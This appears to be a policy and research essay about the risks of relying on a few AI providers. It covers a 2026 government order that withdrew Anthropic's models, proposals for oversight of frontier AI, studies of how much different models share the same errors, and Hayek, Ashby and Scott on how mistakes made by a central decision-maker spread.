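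Mythos 5 was harder to replace because, by Anthropic's account, it finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model. Organisations using it to find holes in their own systems therefore had no equal substitute. American organisations waited two weeks to regain access, and many foreign ones waited longer. Although the order was meant to make AI safer, it also interrupted safety testing by cutting off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was still evaluating the models.

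A longer order would have hurt more customers as they built more products on the new model and as Anthropic retired the older ones. An order covering other American companies too could have been much worse. The hospital can protect itself against a fault at Anthropic by keeping a contract with OpenAI, but both companies are American, so the same official can order both to withdraw their models. Suppose the government withdrew every American model once in ten years, for 18 days. The hospital would lose an average of about 43 hours a year, more than twice the 18 hours it would lose to technical failures with two providers whose failures are partly linked. Adding a third American provider would not protect it from such an order, but running a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers might.

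Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak. A mild version of this happened within two weeks. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The public still had no access to Fable 5, so for a few days ordinary customers could not use either company's newest models, though the previous generation remained on sale.

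### From voluntary testing to a de facto licence

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out a much gentler system. Under it, the government designs classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government pick together.

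One clause of the order states that nothing in its section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the later treatment of Anthropic a stark contradiction of this promise. The treatment did not contradict the clause in a narrow legal sense, because the clause limits only its own section and Lutnick relied on export law. But that distinction may not matter much to a company deciding whether to cooperate.

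Lutnick's legal authority is also in doubt. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter that two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent him on June 18, describes the order as an "is informed" notice. Such a notice lets the department tell one company that a particular product needs a licence without first writing a general rule. The members asked what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had skipped the consultation the law requires for emerging technologies.

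The model never leaves Anthropic's control, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Legion argues that no existing export category covers this and that Congress would have to clearly authorise such a power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

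OpenAI's experience suggests the order had already changed other companies' behaviour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the limited release of GPT-5.6 as bad news and wrote that the company had been planning open access. OpenAI shared its list of partners with the government, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI did not formally need permission. Lutnick had also used the language of approval about Anthropic, writing that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

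The White House finished its voluntary framework on August 1 but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, then sued four government offices for them on September 1, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments. A foreign safety institute can't plan its tests without this information.

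### How much discretion should officials have?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that someone should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic wrote on the night of the order that the government should have this power, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict models temporarily. The argument for acting quickly is that attackers can use a jailbreak within hours, while writing a regulation usually takes months. Publishing the evidence before acting could also teach attackers the technique.

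Critics object to how much officials can decide alone and in secret. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* places Executive Order 14409 in a wider style of government, in which officials control something others need, such as access to a key technology, and use that control to reward allies, punish opponents and set rules without ordinary rulemaking. The order fits this description because the tests are classified, the term "trusted partner" is undefined, and nothing limits how long access to a model may be restricted to a chosen few. The essay also argues that leading AI companies may like this arrangement because it makes them gatekeepers and keeps smaller rivals out.

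Anthropic's case supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Anthropic was a leading company with close ties to the security agencies, yet it lost its best products in an evening. Being an insider protects a company only while it stays in favour. The Center for American Progress gives more alarming examples, such as a president who secretly grants one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. These examples are hypothetical, but while the rules stay secret, outsiders would find it hard to notice if one came true.

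Rasser proposes a way to act fast with less discretion. A new agency, built on CAISI, would review models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then temporarily restrict the model. It would issue a written decision within 30 days, which a court could review. The restriction would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring. Rasser answers the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in three days by saying that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run.

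This might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because a temporary restriction could last longer than the 18 days in June. But someone independent would have had to confirm the danger, and most customers might have kept their access in the meantime. It would need far more staff. CAISI has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

Rasser also answers the worry that companies would capture such an agency. He points out that in June a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown, with no independent check and no public record. That competitor, Amazon, also stood to lose from the shutdown because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. But a system that relies on such reports still gives an advantage to executives who can reach a cabinet secretary.

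### The accord and three bills

In September, a public argument about slowing AI development pushed the White House and Congress to act. Company leaders signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models with President Trump on September 29. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

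Three proposals in Congress would give the government binding power to block dangerous AI models, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican. Each would also set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models.

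| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 order | Commerce Secretary | No specific reasons in the letter; a private company's report prompted it |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director designates models; developers agree early access with officials | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| White House accord | Companies, under deadlines from the White House | Outside audits |
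| FRONTIER Act | New regulator, with power to block | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator, which must approve each advanced model before release | Evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New regulator, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluations, with government staff inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act would do the most to move decisions to before a model's release, when a refusal does less sudden damage because no customer depends on the model yet. But advance approval would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Amazon found the jailbreak after Fable 5 had launched, even though the government had helped test the model beforehand. Any system that can respond to new discoveries needs some power to restrict models already in use, so it also needs rules about how much notice customers get and which older versions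 stay available.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. An earlier July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

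A company that disagrees with a formal decision can ask a court whether the regulator followed the law, but a company that "voluntarily" delays a model at the government's request has no decision to challenge. Even a formal right of appeal may go unused if only developers have it. In June a small customer took the export order to court, while Anthropic stayed out of the case and thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A developer that will need the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason not to sue over the current one, so customers may need their own right of appeal.

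## Does using the same models make everyone's errors coincide?

A model that is working normally can still do widespread harm by making the same mistake everywhere, such as underrating a rare symptom in every hospital that uses it. Buying a different company's model protects patients only if that model makes different mistakes. Most research on this problem concerns hiring, where an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer hopes the next will judge differently.

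### How a better ranking can leave both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even in ordinary times, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Earlier critics of monoculture had worried mainly that a shared algorithm would fail everywhere at once when conditions changed, though they thought it might improve decisions in ordinary times.

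In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every applicant has a true value, the same for both firms, but the firms can't see it and have to rely on imperfect rankings. Each firm can use either a private ranking by its own recruiter or a shared ranking that a company supplies to both. The private rankings are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The shared ranking is more accurate than either. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

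The result depends on two conditions, both about the firm that hires second:

- **Preference for the first position.** Suppose two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first. On average, the person at the top of either list is still better than the person in second place on it. The firm that hires second therefore does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on its rival's list.
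- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to have left the best person behind.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm will prefer to use whatever its rival does. Both firms would still do better on average if they both kept their private rankings.

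The proof starts with a rival that already uses the shared ranking. If that ranking is no more accurate than a private one, the other firm prefers to stay private, by the first condition. If it is almost perfect, the firm prefers to share. At some level of accuracy in between, sharing gives the firm exactly what it would get by staying private against a rival with the better ranking. By the second condition, this is less than it would get if both stayed private. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than that level, each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but both end up worse off than if they had stayed private. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver down because it is in each driver's interest to use it.

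### An example with three applicants

Suppose the three applicants are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings. Each pair of applicants that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, so a smaller factor means more accurate rankings. Let the factor be 0.5 for private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one.

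| Ranking, by applicants' value | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability, private | Probability, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The firm that hires first gains from the shared ranking. Its average hire is worth 2.472, compared with 2.429 from a private ranking.

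The firm that hires second loses. If both use the shared ranking, it gets whoever is in second place, worth 2.000 on average. If both use private rankings, its average depends on whom the first firm took:

- The first firm takes the best applicant 4/7 of the time, and the second firm's hire is then worth 1.667 on average.
- It takes the middle applicant 2/7 of the time, which leaves the second firm with 2.524.
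- It takes the worst applicant 1/7 of the time, which leaves the second firm with 2.667.

The second firm's average, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.054. The two hires are therefore worth a total of 2.429 + 2.054 = 4.483 with private rankings and 2.472 + 2.000 = 4.472 with the shared ranking.

Each firm is equally likely to hire first, so its expected result is the average of the two positions:

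| | Rival uses private ranking | Rival uses shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses private ranking | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses shared ranking | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Sharing is better in both columns, so both firms share, and each ends up with 2.236 instead of 2.241.

The loss is tiny, about 0.25% of the total, or 2.3% of what the rankings add over hiring at random, which would give a total of 4. With private rankings at 0.5, the trap exists only if the shared factor is between about 0.450 and 0.468. Below that range the shared ranking is good enough to make both firms better off, and above it a firm whose rival has adopted the ranking prefers to stay private. In this example the total is highest, at 4.505, when one firm uses the shared ranking and the other stays private, but the private firm could then do better by switching.

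Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses. With three firms and four applicants, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. In another case the loss is about 4%, though in extreme constructed cases the total falls from positive to negative. Under some assumptions about errors, sharing does no harm. In one simulation with fifteen applicants, a firm that hired second did better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. The theorem weakens the assumption that a more accurate shared system must improve decisions overall, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss in ordinary times.

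### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The private rankings in this model have independent errors. Real firms that avoid a shared system may instead buy AI models from different companies, and those models may have a lot in common.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed an early way to measure how much systems' errors coincide. They count the people whom all the systems fail, then divide by the number expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 3 means that the number of people whom all the systems fail is three times the expected number.

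They tested whether shared training data raises this ratio, using small models that predicted outcomes such as employment and credit risk. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others learned from separate records from the same source. Both kinds were about equally accurate, but when models shared records, more of their failures generally fell on the same people. The pattern was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

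Building on the same large model had less consistent effects. In tests on face images, models trained from scratch on a small dataset had more failures in common than models adapted from one large pretrained model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the large model's broader training data kept the adapted models from learning the small dataset's quirks. Using the same base model may therefore sometimes reduce shared errors.

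The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For pairs of models, it measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
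| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for which company made them. On HELM, a typical increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while having the same developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

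Shared errors can mislead anyone who uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This made weaker models look better than they were, especially if they came from the same company as the grader. A hospital that bought a second model to review the first one's decisions on urgency could miss the mistakes both models make.

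Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now far behind the best models, to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

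That conclusion is too strong, because the way Spiro measures errors creates much of the correlation. An error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people forecast coin tosses by each independently picking a random probability between 0 and 1, their errors still have a correlation of 0.75. A fair comparison with humans would need individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

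All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. Spiro found no clear sign that this bias had affected Metaculus users' forecasts after ChatGPT's release, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Before the release, the users' own errors already followed a similar pattern across five topics. With so few topics, this may be chance, but if models learn their biases from human writing, human reviewers may share some of them.

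### How much agreement should we expect?

Two models may fail on the same cases because those cases are hard. Suppose half of all referrals are easy and half are hard, and each of two models misjudges 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each model is then wrong on 30% of referrals overall. If only the difficulty of the cases connects their errors, both models will be wrong on 13% of referrals, rather than the 9% we would get by multiplying their overall error rates.

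Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the same two leaderboards. Garg also worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan on the 2021 model. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A wrong answer that nearly every model chooses counts as hard to avoid. On HELM, this adjustment removed most of the apparent correlation and made some correlations slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some correlation remained, and it seemed to vary by developer and model family rather than by subject.

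But the adjustment can also hide real monoculture. It estimates a question's difficulty only from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them almost vanished, then reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The HELM data therefore can't settle whether its models are nearly independent or so similar that the method can't detect the similarity. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any correlation, so they recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons and checking whether the conclusion changes between them.

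Both models may misjudge a patient because the case is hard or because the models are too similar. The effect on the patient is the same, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If experienced nurses miss the same cases, going back to nurses will not help.

A hospital can measure how much two models' errors overlap without settling the argument about baselines. It could run both models on 1,000 past referrals that turned out to be urgent. Suppose each model misses 50 of them. If the misses were independent, both models would miss about two or three of the same referrals. If they both miss the same 30, the second model catches only 20 of the first one's 50 mistakes. The hospital can then ask nurses to sort the same 1,000 referrals and see how many of those 30 they catch.

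### Does a shared model shut more people out?

Systemic exclusion means that every decision-maker a person turns to rejects them. Kim and colleagues simulated it by having twenty language models score real résumés against real job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants for the same job. When twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked a quarter of the applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview.

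The gap shows that the models' rankings are far from independent, but it exaggerates the harm, since nobody wants firms to choose at random. If twenty firms each pick a quarter of applicants, they will all reject the same people whether every firm judges perfectly or every firm uses the same bad model. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, and the simulation does not show how many.

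One person can have twenty interviews but usually takes only one job. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, so 30 people would be left out whatever the firms did. Using a single model for everyone helped applicants in some ways. Those it ranked highly received many offers and could take the one they liked best. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times when firms chose at random, so people without the time to apply widely lost less. The firms, however, were worst at hiring the best people when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. These models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but their better accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

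In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture in general by arguing that the number of jobs is fixed however applicants are ranked. If there are 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without one under any system. A shared ranking also does not shut out the runner-up, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

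They also reject the argument that separate algorithms protect disadvantaged groups, which relies on the idea that 90 algorithms seem much less likely to all be biased against a group than a single one. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second still gets no job if each algorithm ranks a different person first. Separate algorithms can thus exclude a whole group even if none of them is extremely biased, though a single extremely biased algorithm can exclude a group that separate ones would not. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either system may be worse, depending on the algorithms' biases.

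Another worry is that a shared algorithm would reject the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm takes account of new qualifications and experience, and that separate algorithms can be just as rigid. Suppose one firm ranks three people A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. A and C get jobs and B does not. If both rankings reverse the following year, the result is the same. This example shows that separate algorithms can keep excluding the same person, but not how often they do.

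The argument from fixed numbers is convincing for jobs and university places. It is weaker when a decision-maker accepts everyone above a certain standard, because a shared mistake can then reduce the total number accepted, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. Medical decisions often work this way. If a shared model fails to recognise a heart attack, no other patient gains an equal benefit. Hedden and Raghavan's defence does not yet cover medicine or criminal justice, which they leave to future research.

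### How large can the loss be?

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in the hiring model. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The "price of anarchy" is the best possible total value divided by the worst total that can result when every firm chooses its ranking in its own interest. This ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, so self-interested choices can lose at most half of the possible value.

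This follows from comparing the firms' selfish choices with the best arrangement. When firms choose selfishly, some of the people they would hire under the best arrangement are unavailable because other firms have already hired them. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the selfish choices achieve at least half of it. Otherwise, the people still available when each firm's turn comes account for more than half of the best total. Each firm could then expect to get at least its share of that amount by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be getting at least that much between them.

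No smaller limit is possible, as an extreme example shows. Suppose many firms hire from a huge pool in which one applicant is worth 1, another is worth almost 1 and the rest are worth nothing. Firms can use either of two rankings, and all firms using the same ranking see the same order. The first always puts the best applicant at the top but orders the rest at random, while the second always puts both good applicants somewhere near the top. If every firm uses the first, one hires the best applicant but almost certainly none hires the other, so the total value of the hires is about 1. The total would be nearly 2 if every firm used the second, but no firm gains by being the only one to switch. A real market is unlikely to look like this, and the losses in more natural examples are much smaller.

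The limit assumes that, for any two applicants, a ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. Rankings with only random mistakes usually meet this assumption, but systematically biased ones may not. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the proven limit rises from 2 to 5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The hospital's model, which consistently underrates one symptom, might well violate the assumption for patients who have that symptom.

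Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture could do better than separate systems if the shared algorithm combined their estimates. In their simulated markets of 1,000 applicants, averaging all the firms' estimates into one shared score gave the best results, separate estimates came close behind, and an ordinary shared estimate was clearly worse. They doubt that a combined system would always be practical, since somebody would have to collect every firm's information and pay for the work. It would also put every firm under the control of whoever runs it, so it might reduce shared errors while making the other dangers of centralised control worse.

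Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that people may learn too little under a monoculture. Suppose people choose one after another between two options, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, everyone abandons it and no new evidence can correct the mistake. If people are divided into groups that keep separate records, at least one group will probably avoid this. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single group is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better. They add that large online platforms reduce this problem by deliberately trying options that look less promising. A hospital has less freedom to do that. If it rarely examines patients with the rare symptom urgently, it collects little evidence that they need urgent examination.

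None of these results covers shocks, which were the original worry. The limit of 2 applies to average value, which can be good even when many mistakes happen at once, as with outages. A shared model might misjudge every patient with a new disease in the disease's first month, when hospitals are least able to cope.

### Can developers train models to fail differently?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer with one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. It finds that the answer depends on why a model fails.

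Some failures come from chance in training. Many training methods make random choices, such as the values a model starts with, so training again on the same data with new random choices can produce a model that gets right a case the first model got wrong.

Cohen and colleagues prove how much this helps for a particular kind of training method. Suppose the developer keeps the random choices fixed but draws a new set of data from the same source. The method must then give the same answer on any particular case with probability at least 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is small. If a single model is wrong about a case with probability *q*, which must be less than one half, then *k* models trained on the same data with fresh random choices are all wrong with probability at most

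(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*.

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √*ρ* of the data sets that the developer might draw. If *q* is 10% and *ρ* is 1%, for example, then for at least 90% of data sets, the chance that five models all fail is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Five copies of one model would all fail 10% of the time.

A stable training method can still produce varied models. If the answer hardly depends on which data the developer happened to draw, most errors must come from the random choices made in training, and the developer can make those choices again. Such methods need far more data, though, and Cohen and colleagues note that training each model on its own separate data is usually a more efficient way to get the same protection.

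Other failures come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data can't fix those. Suppose one patient record in 1,000 mentions the rare symptom. A random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, in which case every model trained on that set lacks the same information. With 5,000 records the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the probability of a joint failure to *γ* requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor proportional to log(1/*γ*).

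A developer who can't get more data can split the existing data between two models. In a simple setting, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on everything and used twice, even though each may be less accurate by itself. The proofs cover systems that answer yes or no, so they don't show how well this would work for large language models.

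The distinction between the two causes matters even when companies compete. If five companies train on much the same public text, their models may all have the same gaps, and a sixth company that uses that text will have them too. A single company that trained separate models on separate data could offer its customers more varied judgement than all six, although it could still withdraw every model on the same day. A regulator can count providers to learn how many companies can make such decisions, but it has to test their models on the same cases to find out how often they fail together.

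## Why do mistakes made at the top spread and last?

Rival companies can build the same blind spot into their models without anyone choosing it. Other errors begin with a decision at one company, which reaches every user because nobody else has to agree to it. Three older arguments, about planned economies, regulators in machines and animals, and ambitious states, help explain why central decision-makers get things wrong and are slow to find out. All three were made before a central decision-maker could have powerful AI and vast amounts of data.

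### Hayek: knowledge that no centre has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) opposed central planning because he thought planners could never obtain the knowledge they needed. He accepted that a group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But economic decisions also depend on temporary local facts, such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or spare stock in a warehouse, and each person knows only a few of these.

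Hayek gave two reasons why this knowledge can't simply be sent to the centre. Statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those differences may matter to the decision. Circumstances also change daily, so a decision that has to wait for the centre may come too late. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

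In the hospital, a nurse may know that the scanner is broken this week, or that patients from one nursing home tend to be sicker than their letters suggest, but the company that trained the model knows neither. Several companies compete in the AI market, so it is not a planned economy. But Hayek placed monopoly halfway between central planning and competition, and a market with three or four large providers also falls somewhere between the two.

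### Can AI bring the knowledge to the centre?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens both obstacles that kept decisions local. It can turn skills people once carried in their heads into data by learning from recordings, sensors and transcripts, and it lets a headquarters process far more information at once.

They compare two arrangements for a business with *N* branches: either headquarters or the local managers own the equipment. If local knowledge can't leave the managers' heads, it is better for the managers to own the equipment, because they then have more reason to keep learning. Once the knowledge can move, and if the branches are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

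*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *K* is the number of branches that headquarters can handle, and *λ* is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters coordinates that branch with others. *α* is the share of the effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. In a chain of 100 cafés where *α* is 0.2 and headquarters can handle only 25, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 4.8 to guarantee that centralising is worthwhile. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

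Some firms centralised in this way long before current AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and call in more staff. The model describes when a well-informed centre does better, but it leaves out the mistakes a centre makes when it wrongly believes it is well informed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions may stay local. Systems that learn from past records handle common cases well but can fail on rare ones, where errors matter most in medicine. They expect this gap to shrink as AI improves. A more persistent problem is that centralisation may give people less reason to build skills. If nurses stop sorting referrals, they may stop learning what the next model would need to learn from them.

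Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. A restaurant chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply, and AI could give an independent restaurant owner the same abilities. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, Acemoglu (2023) doubts that even an all-powerful language model could cope with the dispersed knowledge Hayek described. That is too strong as a general claim, since a model can now read much of what once stayed in people's heads. It is more plausible for things that people never record or have reason to hide.

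Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computer planner with two simulated markets. The planner's average loss, a combined measure of unmet needs, inequality and other harms, was about 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with better trading. However, the planner could use a full table of what each industry needed from the others, and the firms in the markets could not. In a typical simulated world, about 41% of industries also had no firms. Fernández Salguero therefore does not treat the result as evidence that planning is better. Giving the planner the table also assumes away the problem Hayek was writing about.

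### Ashby: a controller needs enough different responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved a limit on any controller, whether an animal, a machine or a government. A controller meets a disturbance and picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then a controller with *R* responses that faces *D* disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*.

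Each response can turn only one disturbance into a given outcome, so *R* responses can turn at most *R* disturbances into that outcome. *D* disturbances therefore produce at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. When variety is measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

If nine kinds of hospital each need a different level of caution from the referral model, and the provider offers three settings, at most three kinds can get exactly the result they need. The provider's task is easier if the hospitals differ less than they seem to. With *D* kinds of hospital and *R* settings, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *D*/(*kR*) if one setting gives the same result in up to *k* kinds. Ashby thought that finding such patterns was often the only hope for a controller that could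 not increase its own capacity.

The law is arithmetic, so no technology can break it, but AI can greatly increase the number of responses available to a regulator. Ashby wondered whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with society's ills. In one of his examples, twenty men may be unable to control the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but able to maintain air conditioners that do it. The extra capacity comes partly from the rooms, because each air conditioner senses the air around it without going through the men. A model that reads each patient's letter gains capacity in the same way.

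The men still have to choose the target temperature. If they choose badly, 2,000 excellent machines will hold 2,000 rooms at the wrong temperature. A provider makes a similar choice when it decides how a model should weigh caution against speed, or honesty against pleasing the user. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says, in Ashby's terms, that forcing a system to follow someone's goals usually reduces the range of ways it can react. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that if a developer builds one set of values into a model before anyone adapts it, its answers will be uniform and poorly specialised.

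Customers may not know what the provider has chosen. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) gave GPT and Claude models identical tests and found that they would recommend materially different ranges of actions. Organisations that buy these models can't see or change the settings that cause the difference, or specify them in a contract. They can restore some variety by adding their own instructions, but a hospital, for example, is unlikely to correct a default it doesn't know about.

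### Scott: plans that leave out what they depend on

*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) examines large schemes that harmed the people they were supposed to help. Scott argues that officials can't govern millions of people without simplifying. They replace tangled local customs with standard surnames, measures and land registers, and use the power of the state to make life fit those categories. But every formal plan relies on informal habits and improvisation that no planner could write down, and a plan that ignores or suppresses them fails. For example, workers can bring a factory almost to a halt by following every rule to the letter.

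The failure can take a long time to show. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to measure forests by their volume of timber, and then planted forests that were easier to measure, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. These gave steady, cheap yields for nearly a century, as Scott recalls in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). Then growth fell steeply, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that helped to build the soil, and the new trees had been living off the soil left by the old forest.

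Scott thought a full-scale disaster needed three things besides simplification: an overconfident faith in scientific design, an authoritarian state willing to impose it, and a society too weak to resist. AI companies certainly simplify, and some of their leaders may have that faith. But they can't force people to use their products, and most of their customers can complain, sue or leave. So Scott's argument is a good reason to expect damaging blunders from these companies. It would also be a reason to fear something much worse if a government made one system compulsory, or if users had no way to leave.

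Scott held that large companies standardise the world as much as states do, except that for a company "simplification must pay". His argument is therefore easier to apply to AI developers than Hayek's, which mostly concerns the planning of whole economies. The economist DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, read Scott's book as the last stage of the long campaign by Hayek's school against central planning, but Scott had already rejected that reading by including companies in his argument.

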